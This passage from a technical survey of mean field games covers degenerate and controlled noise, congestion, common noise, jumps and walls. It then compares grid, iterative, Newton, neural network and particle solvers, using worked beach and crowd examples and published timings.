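For local couplings, *Second order mean field games with degenerate diffusion and local coupling* (2014) notes that the usual fixed-point proofs break down, but obtains a unique weak solution from two optimisation problems. This works without the missing smoothness because a minimiser can exist even if u has kinks. For nonlocal couplings, Mészáros and Osborne note in *Numerical analysis of first-order mean field games under displacement monotonicity* (2026) that existence proofs for noiseless games generally need a separable Hamiltonian and a sufficiently regular initial distribution. Displacement monotonicity removes both requirements because it makes the slope of u Lipschitz in x, which excludes kinks. The corridor and the earlier game with two exits both violate displacement monotonicity.

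Vehicles are a milder case. A driver controls her acceleration, and noise acts on her velocity V but not directly on her position:

dX = V dt, dV = α dt + √(2ν) dB.

The HJB equation then has second derivatives in v only. But random changes in velocity accumulate into random changes in position, with variance (2/3)νt³ after time t. For ν = 1 and t = 0.1 this is 0.0007, compared with 0.2 for a pedestrian whose position is directly subject to noise. The smoothing in x is weak, but u can still be smooth.

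Without noise on velocity, kinks return in the value function u. *A variational approach to first order kinetic Mean Field Games* (2021) describes earlier solutions of this noiseless game in which u is a viscosity solution and the population's equation holds only after integration against smooth test functions. *Kinetic-type Mean Field Games with Non-separable Local Hamiltonians* (2024) proves existence and uniqueness for agents who control their acceleration and react to the local density, provided the data are small enough.

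### Agents who choose their noise

Suppose a pedestrian can hold on to a handrail to reduce the jostling. She now chooses a noise strength η as well as a velocity α,

dX = α dt + √(2η) dB,

and pays (η − 1)²/2 for departing from the usual strength of 1, in addition to α²/2. Minimising η∂ₓₓu + (η − 1)²/2 gives η = 1 − ∂ₓₓu, as long as this is positive. She holds on where u has a valley, because noise would raise her expected cost there, and lets the crowd push her around on a ridge. The two equations become

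−∂ₜu − ∂ₓₓu + ½(∂ₓₓu)² + ½(∂ₓu)² = F(x, m),

∂ₜm − ∂ₓₓ( (1 − ∂ₓₓu) m ) − ∂ₓ( m ∂ₓu ) = 0.

The HJB equation is now fully nonlinear, meaning nonlinear in the highest derivatives. The standard proofs rely on the fixed linear term νΔu to smooth the effect of everything else, and this equation has no such term. The population's equation is also harder to handle, because expanding its second term produces a fourth derivative of u, whereas with fixed noise the highest was the second.

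Daniel Lacker proved that equilibria exist in such games by working directly with the control problem. Results on the partial differential equations came later. *A second-order Mean Field Games model with controlled diffusion* (2024) proves existence and uniqueness for one such system, and *Fully nonlinear second-order mean field games with nondifferentiable Hamiltonians* (2025) reports that still only a handful of papers approach these games through such equations.

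*Second-order monotonicity conditions and mean field games with volatility control* (Mou, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) gives the first solution theory for the master equation when agents control their noise. With fixed noise, one has to bound how much the slope of the value function changes when the distribution changes, and controlled noise also requires a bound on the change in its curvature. Lasry-Lions monotonicity is strong enough for both bounds. This condition depends only on the density m, and noise of strength η changes m exactly as the velocity −∂ₓ(ηm)/m would, so the condition covers changes by noise as well as by movement.

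Displacement monotonicity follows individuals, for whom drift and noise are different. Mou and colleagues give the example

G(x, m) = sin(x) ∫ cos(y) m(dy) + x²,

which is displacement monotone but fails the stronger version that controlled noise requires. For separable Hamiltonians and Lasry-Lions monotone costs, they prove that the master equation has exactly one smooth solution, whatever the horizon. The theorem requires that agents cannot reduce their noise below some positive level. It also assumes, rather than proves, that each agent's value function has six bounded derivatives in x.

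### Several best controls

Each bather can only swim left or right at speed 1. Effort adds nothing to the cost, the horizon is T = 1, and the terminal cost is m̄_T x, so each bather wants to finish on the opposite side of the café from the crowd. The crowd's average position starts at 0.5.

If the bathers expect m̄_T > 0, they all swim left and the average ends at −0.5. If they expect m̄_T < 0, they all swim right and it ends at 1.5. Both expectations are wrong, which leaves only m̄_T = 0. The terminal cost is then zero everywhere and every control is optimal, but the average reaches 0 only if three quarters of the bathers swim left and one quarter swim right.

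The derivation fails where it obtains the velocity from the derivative of the Hamiltonian. Here H = |p|, which has a kink at p = 0, and in equilibrium the slope of u is 0 everywhere, so the value function does not determine the bathers' velocities. One remedy is a relaxed control, which assigns a probability to each action. If every bather swims left with probability ¾ at each moment, the average ends at 0. Other rules with the same average velocity also give equilibria. This game is monotone in the sense of Lasry and Lions, so the only reason the equilibrium flow is not unique is that |p| is not strictly convex.

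The best response is now a set of controls, so Schauder's theorem, which requires a single-valued map, does not apply. As the expected m̄_T rises through 0, the resulting average jumps from 1.5 to −0.5. Relaxed controls fill in all the values between, because randomising makes the sets convex. Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if the sets are convex and the map has a closed graph, but it does not determine how an individual bather behaves in that equilibrium.

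Relaxed controls are also useful when the best control is unique. A sequence of controls that switch ever faster between left and right has a limit among relaxed controls but not among ordinary ones. Averboukh and Mayorga use relaxed controls for this reason when they take limits of equilibria.

A kink in H does not always rule out smooth solutions. In Bardi and Fischer's game where bathers are attracted to the crowd's side, the slope of u never reaches 0 before the deadline in either full-speed equilibrium, so both equilibria are smooth solutions of the original equations.

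### Congestion

In a dense crowd, walking itself takes more effort. A general model of this has the Hamiltonian

H(p, m) = |p|^r / ( r(δ + m)^s ), with 1 < r ≤ 2, s > 0 and δ ≥ 0,

where m is the density at the agent's own position. The agent walks at speed |Du|^(r−1)/(δ + m)^s, so s measures how strongly the crowd slows her down. The earlier congestion model is the case r = 2, s = δ = 1. Achdou and Porretta (2017), in *Mean field games with congestion*, study the resulting system

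−∂ₜu − νΔu + |Du|^r / ( r(δ + m)^s ) = F(x, m),

∂ₜm − νΔm − div( m |Du|^(r−2) Du / (δ + m)^s ) = 0.

Suppose that F and G increase with the density and that there are two solutions from the same initial distribution. As in the classical uniqueness proof, let I(t) be the integral of (u₁ − u₂)(m₁ − m₂). Its derivative is

I′ = −∫ (F₁ − F₂)(m₁ − m₂) dx − ∫ E dx,

where

E = (m₁ D_pH₁ − m₂ D_pH₂)·(Du₁ − Du₂) − (H₁ − H₂)(m₁ − m₂).

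For a separable Hamiltonian, convexity in p makes E nonnegative. Here H₁ and H₂ also contain different densities, so convexity in p alone does not guarantee that E is nonnegative.

Graber (2015), in *Weak solutions for mean field games with congestion*, finds the sign of E by moving in a straight line from (m₂, Du₂) to (m₁, Du₁). Write z = m₁ − m₂ and w = Du₁ − Du₂. At the start of the line E is 0, and along it E changes at the rate

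−∂_mH z² + m z (∂_m D_pH)·w + m (D²_ppH w)·w,

evaluated at the current density m and slope p. If this is nonnegative for all m, p, z and w, then E ≥ 0 and the rest of the classical proof goes through. This is Lions's condition from November 2010.

For the congestion Hamiltonian, the worst case is a change w parallel to p. With a = |p|z and w now a signed length, the rate is a positive factor times

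(s/(r(δ + m))) a² − (sm/(δ + m)) a w + (r − 1)m w².

The first and last terms are never negative. The middle one is the interaction between a change in density and a change in slope, and it can have either sign. The other two outweigh it for all a and w exactly when

s·m/(δ + m) ≤ 4(r − 1)/r.

The fraction m/(δ + m) approaches 1 in very dense crowds, so the condition holds at every density if

s ≤ 4(r − 1)/r.

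For quadratic effort (r = 2), the limit is s = 2. If δ = 0 and s = 2, a crowd twice as dense walks a quarter as fast for the same slope of u, so half as many people pass a given point per minute. If s is greater than 2, the proof fails at high densities. For s = 3 and δ = 1, for example, it works only if the density never exceeds 2. Above that density, this proof does not establish uniqueness, but its failure does not imply that a second equilibrium exists.

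Proving that solutions exist is a separate difficulty. Achdou and Porretta explain that smooth solutions are hard to obtain because, in general, there is no known upper bound on the density and no guarantee that it stays positive. They prove that weak solutions exist for every time horizon when s ≤ 4(r − 1)/r, under growth conditions on the data. They also prove that the weak solution is unique under a strict form of the monotonicity condition. If δ = 0, agents can move through an empty place without penalty and H may be undefined there, so Achdou and Porretta need an even weaker notion of solution.

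Graber bounds the density above and below for any s, but only over a short horizon and only if r < (d + 2)/(d + 1) in d dimensions. In the plane this means r < 4/3, so effort has to grow faster than the fourth power of speed, which excludes quadratic effort.

All of this applies to congestion that depends on the density at a single point. If congestion depends on an average over nearby people, displacement monotonicity is the main alternative, since Mészáros and Osborne know of no Lasry-Lions theory for that case.

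The population can also act on the drift directly. If the crowd drags each bather along at velocity κm̄, the Hamiltonian of the original beach game becomes p²/2 − κm̄p. One can still solve this game by hand, and for q = T = 1 the value of β at which there is no equilibrium is

β = 1 + κ/(e^κ − 1).

For κ = 1 this is 1.58, compared with 2 without drag. The drag carries the average further from the café, so a weaker attraction to the far side is enough to make the target diverge.

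### Reacting to what others do

In the earlier example, investors who had to sell their holdings by a deadline reacted to how fast the others sold, because sales move the price. Such a game is a mean field game of controls. Its equations must include the joint distribution of states and controls, because the distribution of states alone no longer contains enough information.

Suppose pedestrians find it easier to walk with the stream, and pay ½(α − λᾱ)² for effort, where ᾱ is the crowd's average velocity. The best velocity is then α = λᾱ − Du. Averaging over the crowd gives

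(1 − λ)ᾱ = −(average of Du).

For λ = ½, the crowd moves twice as fast as if nobody reacted to the stream. For λ = 1, no average velocity is consistent unless the average slope is 0, in which case any average velocity is. For λ = 2, the only consistent average velocity points towards higher costs.

One therefore has to solve a fixed-point problem at every instant before writing down the two equations. Liu and colleagues assume that this problem has exactly one solution and substitute it into the Hamiltonian. The new Hamiltonian depends on the joint distribution of the agents' positions and the value function's slopes, and is generally non-separable even when the original costs look simple.

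The costs in such games may also be a non-smooth function of the crowd. For example, a station might charge a fee proportional to the number of people above 300 on a platform, so the fee has a kink at 300. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Master Equations for Mean Field Game of Controls*, require only that costs be Lipschitz in the distribution. Under either monotonicity condition, they prove that the master equation has a unique weak solution, even when the noise does not act in every direction. They also show that five notions of weak solution from the literature agree under suitable assumptions. For games of controls with a potential, *Weak Solutions for Potential Mean Field Games of Controls* (2020) handles such noise using optimisation, as in games where agents do not interact through their controls.

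### Randomness that everyone shares

Now let waves push all the bathers at once:

dX = α dt + √(2ν) dB + √(2ν₀) dW.

Each bather has her own B, but W is the same for everyone, so the measure flow is random. At time t, m(t) is the distribution of a bather's position given the waves so far. Nobody can compute the flow in advance, and the two equations become stochastic:

du = [ −(ν + ν₀)Δu + H(x, Du, m) − 2ν₀ div v ] dt + √(2ν₀) v·dW,

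dm = [ (ν + ν₀)Δm + div( m D_pH(x, Du, m) ) ] dt − √(2ν₀) div( m dW ).

The equations have a third unknown, v(t, x). The terminal condition u(T, x) = G(x, m(T)) depends on all the waves up to T, but the value function u(t, x) can depend only on those up to t. The term with v updates u as new waves arrive.

In the beach game, the earlier formula for the target c still holds, but the average in it is random. For q = T = 1 and β = 0.5, a wave that moves everyone 0.1 to the right at the start moves the target by 0.033.

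Common noise can destroy an equilibrium. At β = 3, the game without waves has an equilibrium in which the bathers' average position passes the café at exactly t = ½. With waves, however weak, the bathers would have to correct for every earlier push by that moment. The variance of the velocities they need grows without bound as t approaches ½, and the expected cost is infinite.

It can also remove surplus equilibria. With the target 3 tanh(m̄_T) and an initial average of 0, the game without waves has three. With waves, the average slope s of the value function depends on the time and the current average through

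∂ₜs − s ∂s/∂m̄ + ν₀ ∂²s/∂m̄² = 0, with s = m̄ − 3 tanh(m̄) at time T.

This is Burgers' equation with viscosity, solved backward from the deadline, and it has a single smooth solution for these terminal values. The equilibrium is then unique, and the waves determine which side the crowd goes to. Bardi and Fischer mention a similar example by Tchuendom.

To handle the general stochastic equations, Cardaliaguet and colleagues measure positions in coordinates that move with the common noise. This removes the common noise from the population's equation, but the costs become random and the HJB equation remains stochastic. They prove that solutions exist under mild assumptions, even when the agents' individual noise does not act in every direction. In these solutions, the population may depend on randomness other than the common noise. Under a monotonicity condition, the solution is unique and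 the common noise alone determines it.

A major player is another source of shared randomness. Suppose an ice-cream van drives along the beach. The bathers want to be near it, so their distribution depends on its random path. The driver also wants to be near the bathers, but cannot take the measure flow as given, because the whole crowd moves when the van does. The argument that one player's deviation has an effect of order 1/N fails for the driver, whose optimisation has to include the crowd's response.

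This leads to two coupled master equations, one for the van and one for a typical bather. In *Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations*, Mou, Zhang and Zhou (2026) prove that these equations have a unique smooth solution over a short horizon, even with partial noise. Their method also covers controlled noise and games where the population and the representative agent have different drifts. For constant noise strengths, François Delarue and Chenchen Mou had already proved existence and uniqueness over any horizon under Lasry-Lions monotonicity, but their proof required individual noise in every direction. Mou and colleagues describe the problem for general games as largely open, especially over long horizons.

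### Jumps and walls

A firm's machines break down at random times, at rate λ, and each breakdown reduces its capacity X by 1. Itô's formula relied on the agent moving only a little in a short time, which is no longer true. Instead of a second derivative, the left side of the HJB equation gains the term

−λ[ u(t, x − 1) − u(t, x) ],

and the right side of the Fokker-Planck equation gains λ[m(t, x + 1) − m(t, x)]. The equation at one point now contains values from another. Rare jumps also do little to smooth u. A firm at a kink has a probability of e^(−λh) of no breakdown during the next h units of time, so the kink can survive. In the finite-state games of Cecchin and colleagues, agents move only by jumps, but there u has just one value per state and smoothness in x is not an issue.

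Very frequent small jumps can smooth u much as Brownian motion does. *On fully nonlinear parabolic mean field games with nonlocal and local diffusions* (2021) proves that solutions exist and are unique when agents control the speed of a process made of such jumps, although one case relies on an unproved conjecture about regularity. *A strongly degenerate fully nonlinear mean field game with nonlocal diffusion* (2024) extends this to agents who can switch the noise off, and to jumps that don't occur in every direction. The paper describes its model as the first known degenerate game with controlled diffusion.

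Walls cause a different problem. The founding models are set on the real line or in a periodic box, which have no walls. Suppose there is a wall at x = 1 and bathers without noise start uniformly between −1 and 1, with T = 1, effort cost α²/2 and terminal cost ½(x − 2)². A bather who starts at x would finish at (x + 2)/2 if there were no wall, so everyone who starts to the right of 0 finishes at the wall. Half of the population is then at a single point, where a local crowding cost such as log m is undefined.

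For drivers, a wall also affects the value function u. Suppose a car heads for a wall at speed v from distance d, long before the deadline, and the driver's running cost is half the square of her acceleration. Her total cost of stopping in time is at least 2v³/(9d), which grows without bound as d approaches zero. The existence proof from the section on existence and uniqueness needs a common bound on the slope of u, which does not exist here. *A variational approach to first order kinetic Mean Field Games* mentions results for this case that use mild solutions. A mild solution describes the population by a probability distribution over whole paths, almost all of which are optimal and stay within the walls, and does not require a drift at every point.

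### When nobody knows the dynamics

Each of these theorems starts from a known drift, noise and cost. For a real crowd or market, someone has to estimate them, and an equilibrium can magnify the errors. In the beach game, suppose the water makes a bather who chooses α move at velocity gα. For q = T = m̄₀ = 1, the final average is

m̄_T = 1/(1 + (1 − β)g²).

At β = 1.5, an analyst who assumes g = 1 predicts a final average of 2. The correct average is 2.53 if g is actually 1.1, and 6.45 if g is 1.3. At g = √2, no equilibrium exists.

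Watching the population may not reveal the dynamics either. The bathers who spent all afternoon on the beach settled into a distribution with variance 2 and drifted towards the café at velocity −x/2. Driftwood in a current of −x/2, with the same noise, would have the same distribution and paths. The two models' predictions differ only when something changes. If the crowding cost disappeared, for example, the bathers would return to the café twice as fast, but the driftwood's motion would not change.

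## Solving the two equations on a computer

Even when we know the drift, the noise and the costs, most mean field games have no formula for the equilibrium, so we have to compute it numerically. A solver must find u and m over the whole time interval, with u equal to the terminal cost at T and m equal to m₀ at time 0. It must represent both functions by finitely many numbers and solve the resulting equations, which link the values of u and m at all times.

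### A grid that conserves people

In 2010, Yves Achdou and Italo Capuzzo-Dolcetta published a finite-difference scheme that researchers still use. Such a scheme replaces derivatives by differences between neighbouring grid values. Achdou and Laurière write it out for one dimension. Let U_i^n and M_i^n approximate u and m at node i and time step n, with distance h between nodes and Δt between time steps. At each node, u has one slope to the right and one to the left:

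p₁ = (U_{i+1}^n − U_i^n)/h and p₂ = (U_i^n − U_{i−1}^n)/h.

For the effort cost |α|²/2, the scheme replaces |Du|²/2 by

H̃ = ½ min(p₁, 0)² + ½ max(p₂, 0)²,

which counts a slope only if it leads downhill from the node. The HJB equation becomes

−(U_i^{n+1} − U_i^n)/Δt − ν(U_{i+1}^n − 2U_i^n + U_{i−1}^n)/h² + H̃ = F(x_i, M_i^{n+1}).

This is exactly the HJB equation of a random walker that steps right at rate ν/h² + max(−p₁, 0)/h and left at rate ν/h² + max(p₂, 0)/h. With h = 0.1, ν = 0.1 and a slope of −0.5 on both sides, the walker takes on average 15 steps right and 10 steps left per unit of time. It therefore moves right at an average speed of 0.5, the optimal velocity −Du.

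The population has to move at the same rates. Let A be the matrix with the rate from node i to node j in row i and column j, and minus the total departure rate on the diagonal. If U changes by a small amount W, the spatial part of the HJB equation changes by −AW. Row i of A averages over the places an agent at node i might go next. The population at node i depends on arrivals from other nodes, whose rates are in column i. The population therefore evolves according to the transpose of A, also called its adjoint. Achdou and Capuzzo-Dolcetta defined their discrete Fokker-Planck equation by this transposition instead of approximating the divergence separately.

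On the grid, the total population stays at 1 and no density becomes negative. Lasry and Lions's uniqueness proof also carries over, with matrix transposition replacing integration by parts. Both equations are implicit, meaning each step solves for all the new values at once, so the time steps can be long without making the calculation unstable.

Achdou and Laurière report two kinds of convergence theorem for ν > 0. If the original game has a unique smooth solution and its costs satisfy strong forms of Lasry-Lions monotonicity, the grid solution converges to that smooth solution as h and Δt shrink. Without monotonicity, grid solutions still converge along a subsequence to a weak solution if the Hamiltonian is separable, the terminal cost does not depend on the population, the running cost is bounded below, and H satisfies growth conditions.

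The grid also adds noise. The walker above takes 25 steps of length 0.1 per unit of time, so its variance is 0.25 instead of 2ν = 0.2. In general, an agent with speed v behaves as if ν were larger by vh/2.

The main limit of the method is the number of nodes. With 100 points per axis and 100 time steps, u has 10⁶ values in two dimensions, or 8 megabytes. In six dimensions, enough for the position and velocity of a drone, it has 10¹⁴ values, or 800 terabytes, and m needs the same amount.

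### Repeating the best response

The simplest iteration computes the best response repeatedly, using the flow from each round as the expected flow in the next. It handles only one time step at a time. Laurière and Shi (2026), in *Picard-Based Acceleration of Newton Continuation for Mean Field Game PDE Systems*, timed it on a one-dimensional game with 200 time steps and 201 nodes. With damping, which moves the old guess only a fraction θ of the way to the new result, it took 30 rounds and 14.6 seconds.

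Close to an equilibrium, one undamped round multiplies the error by a matrix. The iteration converges there if all eigenvalues λ of this matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Damping changes each eigenvalue to

1 − θ + θλ.

In the beach game, the only eigenvalue that matters is β/2, so any θ below 0.8 repairs the diverging iteration at β = −3.

The iteration has more difficulty converging when there is little noise. Laurière and Shi estimated the largest eigenvalue for a game in which agents start between two valleys of low cost and avoid crowds. As the noise level ν fell, the eigenvalue grew past 1 in absolute value. Sudden changes in the costs also make convergence harder. In their traffic-light game, agents cross a corridor whose middle has a very high cost between times 0.3 and 0.7. The iteration failed with θ = 0.3 and needed 141 rounds with θ = 0.1.

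### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, the flow mₖ that agents expect in round k is the average of all past flows:

mₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/(k+1)) mₖ + (1/(k+1)) · (flow produced by the best response to mₖ).

The steps become shorter over time, so nobody has to choose θ. In the beach game, the error after k rounds is proportional to k^(β/2 − 1). For β = −3 this is k^(−2.5), which is fast enough in practice. For β = 1.5 it is only k^(−1/4), so one more correct digit takes 10,000 times as many rounds. For the same β, the plain iteration removes a quarter of the error in every round. For β = 3 the error grows like √k.

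*High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the known general results. Fictitious play converges for potential games. With weights p/(k+p) in place of 1/(k+1), the error is at most of order k^(−p), and a later result extends this rate to games without a potential under further assumptions. In the beach game at β = 1.5, these weights give a rate of k^(−p/4). Every round still requires a full best response, which takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

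### Policy iteration

A full best response requires solving a nonlinear HJB equation. Policy iteration replaces it with a linear one. Given a control αₖ, a round has three steps:

1. Solve the Fokker-Planck equation with drift αₖ to get the flow mₖ.
2. Compute the cost of continuing to use αₖ against this flow, from the linear equation −∂ₜu − νΔu − αₖ·Du = L(x, αₖ) + F(x, mₖ).
3. Set αₖ₊₁ = −D_pH(x, Du).

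With the flow held fixed, this iteration is Newton's method for the HJB equation, since −αₖ·p − L(x, αₖ) is the tangent to H at the previous slope. It converges very quickly once it is close to the solution. For the bathers, who start with α = 0, the coefficient P at time 0 is 1 after the first round, 0.568 after the second and 0.501 after the third, compared with an exact value of 0.5.

However, the flow changes from round to round. Once P has settled, each round moves the bathers' target exactly as a full best response would, so undamped policy iteration also diverges at β = −3. Policy iteration needs less computation per round, but it doesn't make the loop between agent and population more stable. Mészáros and Osborne cite convergence proofs for separable Hamiltonians and one analysis for a non-separable game with noise.

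### Newton's method with continuation

Newton's method treats all values of U and M at all times as one long vector. In each round it linearizes the equations around the current guess and solves for both functions together, so it accounts for the feedback between them. The bathers' condition c = β(1 + c)/2 is linear, so Newton's method solves it in one step for every β except 2. This includes β = 3, where damping and averaging both fail.

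With a nonlinear condition, the equilibrium a solver finds can depend on the first guess. When the target is 3 tanh(m̄_T) and the average starts at 0, the equilibria satisfy m̄_T = 1.5 tanh(m̄_T). Starting from a guess of 0.3, Newton's method converges to the equilibrium at 0. From 0.6 it jumps to −2.45 and converges to −1.29, and from 0.7 it jumps to about 5 and converges to 1.29. Yan, Yang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Globally Convergent Flow for Time-Dependent Mean Field Games* that such solvers mostly converge only from good initial guesses.

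Laurière and Shi get these guesses by continuation. They first solve the game with a lot of noise, where a crude guess is enough, then lower the noise ν in steps, starting each calculation from the previous solution. If a step fails, they try a smaller one. In the traffic-light game, this method reached ν = 0.001 in 7.6 seconds, while damped best responses took 25.7 seconds at the easier value ν = 0.02.

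The main weakness of Newton's method is the large linear systems it has to solve. In the one-dimensional game that took 14.6 seconds with best responses, its matrix has 80,802 rows, and the calculation took 2,008 seconds, most of them spent on attempts that failed. The systems are much harder to solve in two dimensions. For a 50 × 50 grid with only ten time steps, the matrix has 455,000 nonzero entries, but the factors that a standard direct solver computes from it have 129 million, and one factorisation took over five minutes.

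Laurière and Shi therefore combined damped best responses with Newton's method. In their two-valley game, on a 128 × 128 grid with ten time steps, damped best responses failed below ν = 0.01. Newton's method alone took 12.9 hours to reach ν = 0.0001. Using damped best responses down to ν = 0.01 and Newton's method from there took 5.4 hours.

On a 16 × 16 grid, best responses reached a nominal ν of 0.0001 without help, but the effective noise was much higher. The nodes are 0.31 apart, so for an agent with speed 1 the grid adds about 0.16 to ν, over a thousand times the nominal value.

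Best responses can be more practical than Newton's method for non-separable games. Laurière and Shi also solved a two-dimensional congestion game in which walking takes more effort when the average density nearby is high. Since this average depends on the whole population, large blocks of Newton's matrix have no zero entries. On a 200 × 200 grid with 20 time steps, storing just one quarter of the matrix would take more than 250 gigabytes. Best responses don't use this matrix, and they worked with θ = 0.2.

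### A flow that converges from anywhere

Lasry-Lions monotonicity makes it possible to avoid the search for a good first guess. Suppose we have some u and m that do not solve the equations. Let

r = ∂ₜu + νΔu − H(x, Du) + F(x, m),

which is positive where an agent's current cost is higher than u accounts for, and let R be the left side of the Fokker-Planck equation. Yan and colleagues let both functions evolve in an artificial time s:

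dm/ds = −m(r − r̄) and du/ds = −R,

where r̄ is the population average of r at the given time t. People thus leave places that are more expensive than expected. For the simpler rule dm/ds = −r, the calculation from the uniqueness proof shows that the distance to the solution never increases. That rule can produce negative densities, though. The factor m prevents this, and subtracting r̄ keeps the total population at 1.

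Yan and colleagues prove that this flow converges from any positive starting density to the equilibrium of the discretised game, up to constants in u that are easy to recover. The result requires a separable Hamiltonian, a terminal cost that does not depend on the population, and a local crowding cost that strictly increases with the density, but the game need not have a potential.

### Neural networks instead of a grid

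All these methods store functions on a grid, so none of them can handle six dimensions at the resolution above. A neural network is a formula with adjustable parameters, and the number of parameters doesn't have to grow exponentially with the dimension. It can be trained in several ways.

The most direct method is to substitute one neural network for u and another for m in the two equations. Training minimises the average squared residual (the amount by which the equations fail to hold) at randomly chosen times and positions, plus the errors at time 0 and time T. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why this becomes computationally demanding in *Deep Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Mean-Field Games with Regenerative Reformulation*. The equations contain second derivatives in every coordinate, and averages over the population are high-dimensional integrals. The same points must also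 suit both equations and these integrals.

The density can also be too small for ordinary double-precision numbers. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, for example, has a peak density of about 10⁻³⁹⁹. When the dynamics have no noise, a small residual is weak evidence of a correct solution, because many wrong functions satisfy the HJB equation at almost every point.

For potential games, one can instead train two neural networks on a saddle-point problem. One network generates agents' positions and is trained to lower Lasry and Lions's functional for the whole population. The other represents the multiplier u and is trained to raise the penalty for violating the Fokker-Planck equation. The integrals become averages over generated agents, so the method doesn't need to compute the density. But training may not converge, because the two networks are optimized in opposite directions. Even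 on the simplest saddle, the function xy, alternating gradient steps circle the solution without approaching it.

A third approach follows agents along their random paths. If X is an optimal path, Itô's formula and the HJB equation give

dX = −Z dt + √(2ν) dB,

dY = −( ½|Z|² + F(X, m) ) dt + √(2ν) Z·dB,

where Y = u(t, X) is the remaining cost and Z = Du(t, X) is the slope. This is a forward-backward stochastic differential equation, because we know X at time 0 and Y at time T. Networks supply a guess for Y at time 0 and for Z at all times. A computer then simulates many agents forward together, takes m from their positions, and adjusts the networks to reduce the average squared gap between Y and G(X, m) at time T. Learning Z at every time avoids the unstable step of computing it from u at time 0, but each round of training has to simulate whole paths. Carmona and Laurière (2021), in *Convergence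 Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms for the Numerical Solution*, analysed the convergence of machine-learning methods for games and control problems with a deadline.

### Ten thousand dimensions

Fang and colleagues avoid both second derivatives and whole paths. They keep about a million particles, each with its own position and time. In every round they move a tenth of the particles forward by a time step of T/100, and particles that reach the deadline return to a random starting position. The particles together thus represent the flow at every time.

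One network represents the control and another the value function v. Over a step of length h, the quantity

h·(running cost) + v(next position) − v(current position)

should be zero on average, wherever the particle is. A third network looks for weightings of the particles that reveal the largest violation, and v adjusts to remove it. The control network then lowers the average of the same quantity. This is a form of policy iteration with a gradually changing population.

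In linear-quadratic games with 1,000 dimensions, the largest relative error in v at the test points, averaged over five runs, was at most 4.3 per cent. Each run took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors, only twice as long as in one dimension. With 10,000 dimensions, a run took 88 minutes.

These tests are easier than the dimension suggests. Agents start on a single line through the 1,000-dimensional space, and the test points for v lie on that line. The drift is linear, and a few ordinary differential equations give the exact solution, so the errors can be measured. The method's tests with nonlinear costs are two-dimensional. In these tests, the drift equals the control, and agents repel each other according to a Gaussian function of distance, so the game has a potential and satisfies Lasry-Lions monotonicity. One of these games is more general in that the strength of its noise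 varies with position and vanishes in places. Without exact solutions, Fang and colleagues could only check that the agents' movements looked sensible and, in one of the games, that training had lowered the cost.

### Particles without noise

In games without noise, a particle's path depends only on its starting point and the velocity field. Yu and colleagues repeat three steps. First, they simulate particles with the current velocity network and compute the costs this crowd creates. Next, they shift each path slightly in the direction that lowers its own cost, while holding the crowd's costs fixed. Finally, they train the network to match the velocities along the new paths, a technique called flow matching.

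Where shifted paths cross, the network learns their average velocity, because a velocity field has only one value at each point. If two equal groups cross at velocities 1 and 3, it learns 2, which lowers the average effort from 2.5 to 2. If the learned average is exact, the distribution of particles at each time stays the same.

Yu and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point when agents do not interact, and at an exponential rate if the costs are also strongly convex. They leave open whether it converges when agents do interact. Their test on a game without a potential was two-dimensional, and the solution still violated the optimality conditions by about 0.1. In that test, each agent's cost depends on the crowd only through the average of e^(−y₂) over the other agents' second coordinates y₂. They also applied the method to images, such as turning pictures of handbags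 into pictures of shoes. That game has a potential, and the crowd matters only at the deadline, when its distribution should resemble that of the target images.

Mészáros and Osborne have a proof for games with non-separable Hamiltonians. They follow each particle's position X and slope p = Du(t, X) through

X′ = −D_pH(X, p, m) and p′ = D_xH(X, p, m),

with X given at time 0 and p equal to D_xG(X, m) at time T. Under displacement monotonicity, paths never cross. For any horizon, the error is then at most a constant times the time step plus the error in representing m₀ by N particles. For suitable initial distributions and well-chosen particles, the second error is of order N^(−1/d). In six dimensions, halving this bound takes 64 times as many particles, as it would with a grid.

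Mészáros and Osborne tested the method on a two-dimensional game with 16 starting points, in which the population pushes every agent along at a speed that depends on where everyone is. Halving the time step roughly halved the error, as the theorem predicts. But the theorem concerns the solution of the discretised equations, which one still has to find. Repeated best responses may fail for long horizons, so they solve one short interval after another, working backward from the deadline, and repeat the whole sweep. This worked up to T = 32 with short enough time steps, but they have not proved that it always converges.

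### How general the test problems are

| Solver | Game | Dimension | Special structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, then Newton (Laurière and Shi) | two valleys | 2 | potential, separable, drift equals control | 5.4 hours for ν = 0.0001 |
| Damped best response (Laurière and Shi) | nonlocal congestion | 2 | drift equals control | worked with θ = 0.2 |
| Networks and particles (Fang and colleagues) | linear-quadratic | 1,000 | linear drift (dependent on the population's average in two of three games), exact solution known | errors of a few per cent, 10 minutes |
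| Flow matching (Yu and colleagues) | asymmetric repulsion | 2 | separable, no noise, drift equals control | residual of about 0.1 |
| Particles (Mészáros and Osborne) | drift depends on the crowd | 2 | displacement monotone, no noise | error proportional to time step |

The high-dimensional games have simple dynamics. Two of the three 1,000-dimensional games have a non-separable Hamiltonian because the population's average enters the drift, but they are still linear-quadratic. In the 10,000-dimensional game, the drift equals the control. The non-separable games outside the linear-quadratic class are two-dimensional. Mészáros and Osborne found only three analyses of numerical methods for games with noise and a non-separable Hamiltonian. These cover policy iteration, an algorithm with neural networks, and Newton's method, which converges quadratically for a class of such games. Yan and colleagues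 note that global convergence is less well understood for learning-based solvers than for methods that work directly on a grid.

A road network with drivers who control their acceleration would combine several of the difficulties. Each driver has two position and two velocity variables. With time as a fifth axis and 100 points per axis, storing one function on the grid takes 10¹⁰ values, or 80 gigabytes. Noise acts on velocity but not directly on position, but the convergence theorems for the grid method assume noise in every direction. If drivers also slow down in dense traffic, the Hamiltonian is non-separable, and the convergence proof for the monotone flow no longer applies.

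## Discrete-time models and learning algorithms

The grid scheme of Achdou and Capuzzo-Dolcetta replaced each agent with a random walker who steps between neighbouring nodes. A discrete-time mean field game uses such a walker as the model itself, so there is no differential equation to approximate. Time advances in steps, and a table of transition probabilities describes the dynamics.

### The two equations as sums

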